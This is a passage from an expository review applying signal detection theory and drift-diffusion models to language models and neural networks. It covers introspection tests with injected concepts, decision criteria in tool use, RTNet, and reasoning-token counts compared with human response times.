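In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean dropped the confidence ratings and warned the models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5's criterion moved away from the risky answer in every task, and in the missing "the" task it ranged from −1.43 to 0.77 depending on which answer was risky. The other two models' criteria mostly moved in the right direction but less far. DeepSeek's, for example, went only from 0.14 to 0.31 on the first task. The experiment tested only the direction of the shift, not whether its size was right.

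If the warnings affected only the criterion, d′ should have stayed the same. It showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons, but on the missing-"the" task, GPT-5's d′ differed by up to 41% between conditions. Unequal variances could explain some of that difference, because the criterion moved far. By the formula above, a shift of 1.4 with a slope of 0.8 changes d′ by 0.31, or about 11% of GPT-5's usual value on this task. The rest would have to come from a lower slope or a real change in sensitivity.

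*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how far a stated base rate moves the answers of six language models judging whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. It used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers as the measure of evidence. One prompt stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written, and another stated that 80% were. For an ideal observer, the change from 20% to 80% adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The base models shifted by less than this, much as people do. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, most shifted by more.

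### Injected concepts

Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether a model can detect interference with its own activations. They subtract the activations for neutral text from those for text about a concept, such as bread. They add the resulting vector to the activations at some layer while the model processes other text, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test with the company's Claude models, which sometimes answered yes and named the concept.

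The added vector might push the output towards "yes" whatever the question. Because this push would occur only on trials with an injection, it would raise the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate. Comparing the two rates therefore can't distinguish it from sensitivity. To detect it, an experimenter has to inject the vector and ask a question unrelated to the injection.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "YES". A strong injection at the first layer raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19. If any rise above the starting level counts as a detection, the model detected 97% of these injections, although the logit for "NO" was still higher on average. But the same injection raised "YES" by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer was obviously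 no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was all bias towards "YES".

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation, in the same model, between answers to the question about injection and answers to a control question, whether 1 + 1 = 3. It treats the result as evidence against bias because the average shift on the control question was close to zero. But a general bias would make the two answers rise and fall together across layers and strengths, as they did here, so the result fits the explanation of Hahami and colleagues better.

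Studies of larger models have found more. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) focuses on Gemma 3 27B, and Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection*.

| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
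| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, with an explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The counts of zero false alarms come from few trials, so the true rates could be higher. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 trials on Qwen with an injection and only 30 without. No false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and none in 50 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. With a hit rate of 54%, d′ would be about 1.4 if the true false-alarm rate were 10% and about 2.4 if it were 1%.

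Their control questions revealed a bias specific to the scenario. At many layers, Qwen with an injected thought was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had itself. At a layer and strength where this did not happen, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Claims to detect a thought were more common than either, so bias does not seem to account for all of them. But the models were poor at naming the thought, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

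Gemma could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one only after post-training. The base model answered yes about equally often in both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also provides evidence against a single "yes" direction in the activations. If there were one, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger a detection, but both did in 23% of pairs drawn from the concepts that Gemma detected most easily.

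Removing a direction linked to refusal from the model's activations raised the hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8%. The study interprets this as a sign of an ability that the model normally fails to show, but a lower criterion could equally explain it. With refusal suppressed, d′ is about 1.8. The original model would have had the same d′ if its false-alarm rate was about 0.1%, and at that rate a modest number of trials would probably produce no false alarms.

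Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking the question, so the model had to rely on traces in its stored activations from the earlier text. Their best-known result comes from adding to the prompt a document that explains how a model could have access to such traces. The document seems to have changed both sensitivity and response bias. Calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2 and the criterion fell from 2.8 to 1.3.

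In that study, injection changed the rate of "yes" answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. But it raised the rate by up to 26 points on questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, compared with up to 39 points on the questions about injection. The factual questions are a weak control because, when a model is almost certain that the answer is no, the evidence is so far below the criterion that even a strong general push towards "yes" hardly affects the percentages. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which reports 45% detection in a model that takes both images and text, has the same weakness. Its injections never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated questions, but a general push could have gone unnoticed there too. Comparing logits, as Hahami and colleagues did, avoids this problem. There is also some evidence against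 a uniform push towards "yes". When the prompt included a poetic text about attention, Qwen said yes 47% of the time without an injection, and injecting a concept made it say yes less often.

The best evidence comes from tasks in which saying "yes" doesn't help. Hahami and colleagues used the same small Llama model whose yes-or-no answers reflected only bias. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds the answer "none" to a choice of ten positions, so that the same task can also measure false alarms. Even a small model's answers can therefore depend on where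 the disturbance is, but this doesn't show that the model can tell an internal disturbance from an external one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a test of that distinction with three possible answers (an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither), which the models failed.

### Accuracy, calibration and labels

Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored almost the same on a benchmark that tests how well models decide when to use a tool, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples. The accuracy scores don't show that gemma-2-9b needs to use the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

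Calibration scores, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, can also hide a difference in ability. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. Cacioli found that an instruct version of Llama was better calibrated than Mistral but had a lower sensitivity (1.39 against 1.97). This example is shaky, because Mistral's sensitivity fell to between 1.45 and 1.59 when Cacioli grouped the answers into bins of equal size, and Llama had the larger area under the ROC curve (0.77 against 0.71).

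Both sensitivity and criterion depend on the experimenter's labels. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour dropped from 89% to 57%, well below Llama's 80%. The choice of examples also matters, because c measures the criterion from the midpoint between signal and noise. Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, which gives a c of 0 and a d′ of 2. If the experimenter replaces the unsafe requests with more blatant ones and the same model refuses 98% of them, c falls to about −0.5 and d′ rises to about 3, even though the model hasn't changed.

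Dong and colleagues tried to measure every model's criterion from the same zero point. Each of their 1,880 questions describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule scores how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation, so the correct boundary between "yes" and "no" is the same for every model. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 said yes too rarely. Some of this came from a bias toward the word "No". When the researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant using the tool, they found that four of 16 models had a roughly correct threshold but a strong bias toward that word.

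The answers also did not follow the rule's scale the way graded evidence would suggest. Models approved of actions that left the room no better about as often as they approved of helpful ones, and they were no more likely to approve of a very helpful action than a slightly helpful one. On this scale, their behaviour looks more like the distinct states of a threshold model. A model's criterion on these questions also did not correlate with its criterion on the tool-use benchmark, so the fixed zero did not make the criterion a general trait.

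Dong and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards "yes" and trained each model to imitate its altered copy. This change in criterion did carry over to six other benchmarks, where the models became more likely to act, with almost no change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose where a model had acted too rarely and mostly fell or stayed level where it had acted too often.

The criterion can't explain some failures. In Laubrock's study, the models often rated AI-written texts as less AI-like than human ones, which gives a d′ below zero. A bias towards answering "human" would affect both kinds of text alike and could not reverse their order. Yet probes of the models' activations separated the two kinds well. A low d′ in a model's answers therefore doesn't mean the model lacks the information, and Gupta and Tanwisuth give the same warning about refusals. Laubrock also added about 2,000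 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to one model's training data. Its answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but for chat messages they put the two kinds of text in reverse order.

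## How does the drift-diffusion model explain both a choice and the time it takes?

Signal detection theory represents the evidence on each trial as one number and ignores how long the answer takes. People who hurry make more mistakes, so if Ada is more accurate than Ben but also slower, she may be better at the task or just more patient. The drift-diffusion model can separate these explanations because it assumes that the observer adds up evidence over time until there is enough to answer.

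### Accumulating evidence to a boundary

Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Each moment brings a little evidence, and because the evidence is noisy, some of it points the wrong way. In the model, a running total x starts at a starting point, which is 0 if the person has no bias. In each short interval dt the total changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence accumulates towards the correct answer. The second term is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of s²dt. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches the upper boundary, +a, first and the wrong answer if it reaches the lower boundary, −a, first. Seeing the dots and pressing the button also take time, and the model adds this non-decision time to the time spent accumulating evidence.

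With a starting point of 0, two short formulas follow:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The tanh term equals 2P − 1, where P is the probability of a correct answer. The total ends at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so on average it ends at a(2P − 1). It moves at an average speed of v, so the average time is a(2P − 1)/v.

With s = 1, the formulas give these values:

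| Drift rate | Boundary | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.23 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 1.36 s |
| 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 s |
| 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |

Raising the boundary from 1 to 1.5 increases accuracy by about 7 percentage points and slows the choice by 0.6 seconds. The patient observer and the able observer in the last two rows are equally accurate, but the patient one takes four times as long.

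Doubling v, a and s together changes none of these predictions, so researchers fix s, usually at 1 or 0.1. Many also put the boundaries at 0 and a, which makes a the whole distance between them.

An observed response time includes the non-decision time, so accuracy and mean time can't determine all the parameters. The spread of the times determines the rest. The model predicts a skewed distribution, with many fairly quick answers and a long tail of slow ones. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reports that lowering the drift rate typically delays the slow end of the distribution about four times as much as the fast end. Raising the boundary delays the slow end about twice as much as the fast end. A longer non-decision time delays all answers equally.

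### The sequential probability ratio test

The drift-diffusion model descends from a statistical method that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War for deciding between two hypotheses when data arrive one item at a time. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Being at least 95% sure of either hypothesis requires odds of at least 19 to 1, which takes a lead of eight heads over tails or eight tails over heads. The required lead is the same whether it takes 8 tosses or 80 to reach.

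This procedure is the sequential probability ratio test. Each piece of evidence adds to the log-odds, so the test is a random walk between two boundaries. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues showed in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006) that this walk becomes the diffusion model as the pieces of evidence get smaller and more frequent. A total of x then corresponds to log-odds of 2vx/s². At the boundary, where x = a, the log-odds of being right are therefore 2av/s², which restates the accuracy formula.

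The test is optimal in a precise sense. Among all procedures with the same error rates, it needs the fewest observations on average. An observer with v = s = 1 who always watched for the same length of time would need 1.39 seconds to be right 88.1% of the time, while the diffusion process needs 0.76 on average. The saving comes from stopping early when the evidence happens to be clear. (For the observer with a fixed viewing time, the model reduces to signal detection theory, with a d′ between leftward and rightward motion of 2v√T/s after T seconds.)

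The model can include prior knowledge by shifting the starting point. If rightward motion is three times as likely as leftward, the observer starts with log-odds of ln 3, which corresponds to a shift of 0.55 towards "right" when v = s = 1.

The optimality result doesn't specify how high the boundary should be, because that depends on the observer's goal. Bogacz and colleagues consider several goals, including getting the most correct answers per unit of time. With v = s = 1 and one second per trial spent on everything other than the decision, the best boundary for that goal is about 0.4, which gives only 69% correct. With three seconds, it is about 0.8, which gives 84%. The best boundary is higher in the second case because the extra decision time lengthens each trial by a smaller proportion.

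### Fast and slow errors

The simplest version of the model predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long, which is nearly always false. Every path that ends at the correct boundary has a mirror image that ends at the wrong one, and the correct path is exp(2av/s²) times as probable, however long it takes. With v = s = a = 1, the model predicts 7.4 right answers for each wrong one among both quick and slow responses.

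In real data, errors are usually slower than correct answers when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed. Roger Ratcliff explained slow errors in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon give an example with two equally common drift rates. At the higher rate, answers average 400 ms and 5% are wrong. At the lower rate, they average 600 ms and 20% are wrong. At each rate, correct answers and errors take the same time on average. But most errors come from trials with the lower rate, so overall, errors average 560 ms and correct answers 491 ms.

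Variation in the starting point makes errors faster than correct answers, as Donald Laming showed in 1968. Take v = s = a = 1 and let the total start at +0.5 on half the trials and −0.5 on the others. Most errors then come from trials that started near the wrong boundary, where the total didn't have far to go. Errors average 0.46 seconds and correct answers 0.65. If the drift rate also varies between trials, the model can fit experiments in which errors change from slow to fast. Hurrying lowers the boundary, so the same variation in the starting point matters more and errors tend to be fast.

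The version with these additions and a variable non-decision time is often called the full diffusion model. It fits data better, but Shinn, Lam and Murray (2020), in *A flexible framework for simulating and fitting generalized drift-diffusion models*, point out that modellers introduced the variability to repair specific mismatches with data. Ratcliff and McKoon acknowledge that fits estimate the variability parameters less accurately than the others, partly because errors are rare.

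People are often less confident after slow decisions. This is hard to explain if they always stop at the same total, because they should then always be equally confident, like the coin tosser with a lead of eight heads. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, found that the model can account for this if evidence keeps arriving after the decision and confidence falls with the time taken. Lower confidence after a slow decision makes sense when people don't know how hard a trial is, because a total that took long to build up suggests a hard one.

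Caution can also distort measures of metacognition. In an experiment in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, 32 people judged moving dots, taking an average of 650 ms when instructed to be fast and 832 ms when instructed to be accurate. The instructions affected static measures of confidence, which leave out the time course of the decision, but not a dynamic measure. Two people could therefore differ on a static measure because one is more cautious.

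### The moving-dots task

Much of the evidence for the model comes from the moving-dots task, which neuroscientists also use when recording from monkeys. Some dots move together to the left or right, and the rest jump about at random. The experimenter sets the difficulty by changing the coherence, the proportion of dots that move together.

Ratcliff and McKoon ran three experiments with students. In the first, as coherence rose from 5% to 50%, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and the mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 ms. The model fit the accuracy and the full distributions of response times with only the drift rate changing between conditions. In the second, the students were told to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. Increasing the distance between the boundaries from 0.109 for speed to 0.152 for accuracy captured the effect of the instructions. When told to be accurate,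 the students typically took 120 to 200 ms longer, but their accuracy rose by at most 6 percentage points. In the third, 75% of the dot clouds in a block moved in one direction. This mainly moved the starting point, from roughly midway between the boundaries to about a third of the total distance from the boundary for the common direction.

These experiments test selective influence, the requirement that an experimental change affect only the parameter it should. Difficulty should change the drift rate, instructions to hurry should change the boundary, and unequal base rates should change the starting point. However, the fits to the second experiment used the same drift rates under both instructions. They show that a change in drift wasn't needed to fit the data, but they didn't estimate whether drift changed.

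Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, fitted the model separately to the data from each speed instruction. Their two observers, who were also authors, aimed for average response times of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds at the lowest coherence. From the fastest instruction to the slowest, the boundary rose from about 0.5 to 1.3 (with s = 1). Sensitivity, the drift rate per unit of coherence, fell only from 28 to 25, and non-decision time fell only from 313 to 296 ms.

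Palmer and colleagues also tested the link between accuracy and decision time. If drift is proportional to coherence, the curves for both depend on the same product of boundary and sensitivity. Decision time should then have fallen halfway from its maximum at about 3.5 times the coherence at which accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect. The average ratio for six observers was 3.4. A model in which people wait for a single moment of strong evidence, and guess if none comes, predicts a ratio of 1. Agreement with the drift-diffusion model was poorer when people compared the contrast of two patches, where the ratio was around 3. Still, the model used three parameters to predict the position of one curve from the other, which is a stronger result than a good fit to either.

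### When instructions change more than the boundary

In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) tested whether experts could work out what an experimenter had changed. Twenty students judged moving dots under varying difficulty, instructions and base rates. Dutilh and colleagues turned the results into 14 datasets, each with two conditions, and gave them to 17 teams without saying how the conditions differed. The teams, each using a different method, judged whether the conditions in each dataset differed in ease, caution, bias and non-decision time.

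Assuming that instructions to be accurate change only caution, the teams were right 71% of the time on average, but a team that answered "no difference" every time would have scored 52%. The experiment caused some of the wrong answers, because the base rates did not measurably affect the students' choices when they were trying to be accurate.

Other errors depended on the model. Teams using a diffusion model tended to infer that accuracy instructions lengthened non-decision time, while teams using the linear ballistic accumulator tended to infer that the instructions improved the evidence. In the linear ballistic accumulator, each answer has its own evidence total, which rises in a straight line without moment-to-moment noise, and the first total to reach its boundary determines the choice. All the randomness comes from differences between trials, which makes the model easier to fit.

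The instructions might really have had these additional effects, so Dutilh and colleagues also scored the teams in two other ways. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

| Accuracy instructions assumed to change | Simple diffusion | Full diffusion | Linear ballistic accumulator | No fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 74 | 73 | 66 | 74 |
| Caution and quality of evidence | 78 | 77 | 76 | 84 |
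| Caution and non-decision time | 83 | 78 | 56 | 66 |

The second row leaves out three datasets in which the two effects would conflict. The ranking of the models depends on how the instructions affected the students, and nobody has an independent measure of that. The full diffusion model was no better than the simple one at this task. The two teams in the last column used rules of thumb based on summary statistics, though they drew on years of experience with the models.

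Results from other experiments differ on which parameters the instructions change. In *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, instructions to be fast lowered the boundary and had no clear effect on drift or non-decision time. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, accuracy instructions raised both the boundary and non-decision time, and there was evidence against a change in drift. *Vision for the blind* lists several studies in which hurrying lowered the estimated drift rate. It calls this the most challenging failure, because demanding less evidence shouldn't make the evidence worse. It also notes that many of the excellent fits came from studies that had imposed selective influence in advance.

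One possible explanation is that the drift rate isn't constant. *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* describes a proposal that the information people extract improves over the course of a decision. Hurried answers would then rest mostly on the poor early information, and a model that assumes a constant drift rate would estimate a lower rate for them. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* reports that Smith and Lilburn fitted the Dutilh data well with a model in which drift and noise change over time. If this explanation is right, the instructions may change only the boundary, and the other apparent effects come from fitting too simple a model. But Palmer and colleagues' observers had slightly lower sensitivity when they took longer, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

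### Rival models

Most rivals keep the idea of accumulation and change one of its details. In the leaky competing accumulator of Marius Usher and James McClelland, each answer has its own total. Each total leaks away at a rate k and suppresses the other with a strength w. In a simplified version without the limits on neural activity, subtracting one total from the other gives

d(y₁ − y₂) = [(w − k)(y₁ − y₂) + (I₁ − I₂)]dt + noise

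where I₁ and I₂ are the average inputs. If leak is stronger than suppression, early evidence fades and late evidence counts for more. If suppression is stronger, an early lead feeds on itself and early evidence counts for more. If the two are equal, they cancel, and the difference behaves like the total in the diffusion model.

In the urgency-gating model, evidence barely accumulates. The observer keeps only the last few hundred milliseconds of evidence and multiplies it by an urgency signal that grows until they decide. In *The computations that support simple decision-making*, Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) compared this model with the diffusion model by showing 70 people a brief early pulse of motion that either agreed or disagreed with the later motion. Intuitively, the pulse should matter less in conditions with slower decisions if evidence leaks away, and equally in all conditions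 if it doesn't. The pulse's effect was about the same across conditions, which apparently favoured the diffusion model. But within each condition, the effect was weaker in slower answers, which seemed to favour leakage.

Evans and colleagues then simulated both models and found that the intuitions were wrong. Both models predicted a pulse effect that stayed about the same across conditions and faded within each one, so neither pattern could distinguish them. However, they differed in the size of the effect they predicted. Urgency gating predicted almost no effect, while people showed a clear one, so the diffusion model did better overall, although it overestimated the effect on response times.

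Another proposal is that the boundary falls over time. This can be the best policy when difficulty varies unpredictably, because a total still near zero after a long wait suggests a hard trial, where waiting longer will help little. According to Calder-Travis and colleagues, the evidence that people do this is mixed. Shinn and colleagues tested a model that combined a falling boundary, leakage and a flexible link between coherence and drift. For two highly trained monkeys judging moving dots, it fitted better than the full diffusion model despite having fewer parameters (6 rather than 11). For humans, it fitted no better than the ordinary model. Monkeys and people may therefore use different strategies on the same task.

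### Response times in risky choice

Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. Researchers have still applied it to slower decisions, including choices between gambles, where its fit to response times had received little scrutiny.

Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, tested the model on 14 public datasets with 1,388 people and 199,157 choices. They calculated the drift rate from cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people weigh the amounts and probabilities in a gamble. If one gamble is much more attractive, the drift rate is high and the choice should be quick. The datasets varied considerably in how strongly they showed this pattern, and the model's fit varied with it. The fit was satisfactory when people chose between two gambles that each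 had more than one non-zero outcome, but rather poor when they accepted or rejected a single gamble or chose between simple ones.

Even so, the model's estimates of people's preferences were close to those from prospect theory fitted to the choices alone, with concordance correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). They were close even where the model predicted response times badly. A researcher who wants only to measure preferences may therefore lose little by using the model, but the similar estimates give no reason to think that people accumulate evidence the way it describes. Hellmann and Pachur conclude that a full account of response times would also have to include how people gather information about the gambles.

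## Do neural networks have anything like a response time?

Fitting a drift-diffusion model requires response times, and an ordinary neural network has no useful ones. An image classifier passes every picture through the same layers once, so a blurred digit takes as many operations as a clear one. Similarly, a language model that answers immediately computes its answer in a single pass, however hard the question is. A classifier also gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture, whereas people often change theirs.

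A model's confidence is the simplest substitute for response time. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), models' confidence on logic problems was related to how quickly people answered them, even after controlling for accuracy and for whether a problem's content fitted everyday expectations.

An experimenter can turn a language model's answer probabilities into a response time by drawing answers until "left" leads "right" by three, or the reverse, and counting the draws. This is the coin tosser's procedure from the sequential probability ratio test. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6, this takes about eight draws on average, and at 0.9 it takes fewer than four. The count behaves like a response time in that harder questions take more draws, but only because the experimenter added a stopping rule. Given that rule, the probabilities of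 "left" and "right" determine the whole distribution of the count, so it adds no information about the model.

### Accumulators attached to image networks

RTNet applies a similar idea to pictures. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, trained an image network in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The network processes a picture several times, sampling new weights each time, so its outputs vary. RTNet adds up the outputs for each possible answer and stops when one total reaches a threshold. The number of passes is its response time. Because each answer has its own total, RTNet is closer to the linear ballistic accumulator than to the drift-diffusion model, although its evidence is noisy from moment to moment.

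Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in light or heavy visual noise, with instructions that stressed either speed or accuracy. Each person judged every image twice, and the two answers differed 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the neural network RTNet. Both changed their answers more often when the images were harder or the instructions stressed speed. RTNet also took longer over harder images, and its response times had a long right tail, as people's do.

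Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with three other networks whose response times can vary. One has a classifier at every layer, so it can stop early on an easy image. Only 36 of its 60 trained copies took longer on the harder images, compared with 58 copies of RTNet and all 60 people. Another network has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it, and 59 of its 60 copies took longer on the harder images. But its response times often had two peaks, or a long tail of fast answers instead of slow ones.

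RTNet learned its weight distributions from labelled digits, without any data on human behaviour. Its designers supplied the rest, including the accumulation and the threshold. They also adjusted the noise in the images until each network was as accurate overall as the people, and set separate thresholds to match human accuracy under the two instructions. RTNet's loss of accuracy under time pressure is therefore not a prediction. A better test is whether the same images are hard for RTNet and for people. Across individual new images, its accuracy, response time and confidence did correlate with theirs. The accumulator doesn't determine which handwritten 7 is hard to read, so this agreement must come from what the network learned. Extra passes average out the randomness in the weights, but if most samples of the weights misread an image, RTNet will misread it however long it runs.

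The visual accumulator model relies more on human data. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2025) uses data from an online game in which players indicate which way the central bird in a group is facing and ignore the others. An image network uses the pixels to compute a drift rate for each of the four possible directions, and a linear ballistic accumulator turns these rates into a choice and a response time. For each of 75 players, the researchers fitted the network's weights jointly with a threshold, a non-decision time and the spread of the starting points. In most accumulator studies, researchers instead estimate one drift rate for each condition.

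On images not used for fitting, the models' mean response times correlated with the players' at 0.99, and their accuracy correlated at 0.91. Players were slower and made more errors when the other birds faced a different way from the central one. In the fitted models, the slowing came from a lower drift rate for the correct answer, and the additional errors came from a higher drift rate for the direction of the distracting birds. The models also reproduced smaller effects that nobody had specified, such as slower responses when the birds were near the left or right edge of the window.

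The models did not reproduce the players' fast errors. When the distracting birds conflicted with the middle one, the players' fastest answers were less accurate than their slow ones, while the models' fastest answers were more accurate. This is probably because the network analyses the image once and produces drift rates that stay constant for the rest of the trial. In people, early evidence may come mostly from the distracting birds, until attention narrows to the middle one.

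### Reasoning tokens

A reasoning model can take a variable amount of time without an added accumulator. It writes as much reasoning as it has learned to write in training, then answers. Each token requires another pass through the network, so longer reasoning uses more computation. Seconds are a poor measure of that computation because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, they depend more on the hardware than on how much computation the model does.

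De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the number of reasoning tokens models used with the time people took on the same problems. Of the seven kinds of problem, arithmetic took the fewest tokens and the least time, and ARC puzzles took the most of both. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that token counts from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correlated with human times at 0.57 on average within a task and at 0.97 across tasks.

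The larger correlation is weaker evidence because it rests on only seven points, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1. Hu and Wang tested other models and found a correlation of 0.89 across six of the tasks, with an interval from about 0.28 to 0.99. The within-task correlation of 0.57 is based on many more problems, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in human times.

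Problem length could explain some of this agreement, since longer problems take people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. Arthur (2026) therefore controlled for it statistically in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. The study gave 120 people and eight models 160 items that asked them to choose the better explanation for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The correct explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Such an item has no logical form that would indicate its difficulty to a model.

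After this correction, the correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The best model explained about 35% of the variation that any model could have explained, given the noise in the human times. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, had a correlation of 0.33, which was not reliably higher. Arthur also ran three models repeatedly at their recommended temperatures and averaged the token counts. This raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, probably because a single run is a noisy measure of how many tokens an item usually takes. The increase for R1 was not significant.

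Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from performance. 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy if only one post contains a serious slur and harder if both contain the same one. When the slurs matched, people took 31% longer and the models used 51% to 306% more tokens. Human times include reading and clicking, so these percentages can't be compared directly. Token counts and human times correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but at 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all decisions with the same combination of slurs.

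A lower drift rate for closely matched posts would explain this result, but so would a simple checklist. A model might compare the slurs first and consider the replies and number of likes only if the slurs don't decide the case. It would then write more about closely matched posts because it had more to consider. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning support this explanation, since they mentioned these secondary details more often when the slurs matched.

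### The dispute over token counts

The study by de Varda and colleagues drew three critical letters in 2026, and the team replied to each. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange (Yueqing Hu also wrote one of the letters). Ivan Vankov and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at different effort settings, which are supposed to control how much it reasons. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. They also pointed to long reasoning about sums as trivial as 2 + 2. In their view, the models may have learned to write at length about certain kinds of problem without needing the extra tokens. De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning is linked to accuracy and that its length increases with the complexity of the problem.

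Effort may have had little effect on accuracy because many of the problems were too easy. Arthur found that more effort did improve accuracy on the hardest third of the abductive items. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 fell to chance on larger formal problems with reasoning switched off, but scored almost perfectly at low, medium and high effort. A model can therefore need reasoning to do well but gain nothing from a higher effort setting.

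Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting affects how well token counts match human response times. They ran two GPT-OSS models at three settings on six tasks. The average correlation within tasks was nearly identical at all three settings, and they concluded that training had already fixed how the models distribute tokens across problems. But the setting barely changed the number of tokens. On arithmetic, the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang write that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors were 0.41 to 0.43, and a value below one third would count as moderate evidence of no effect.

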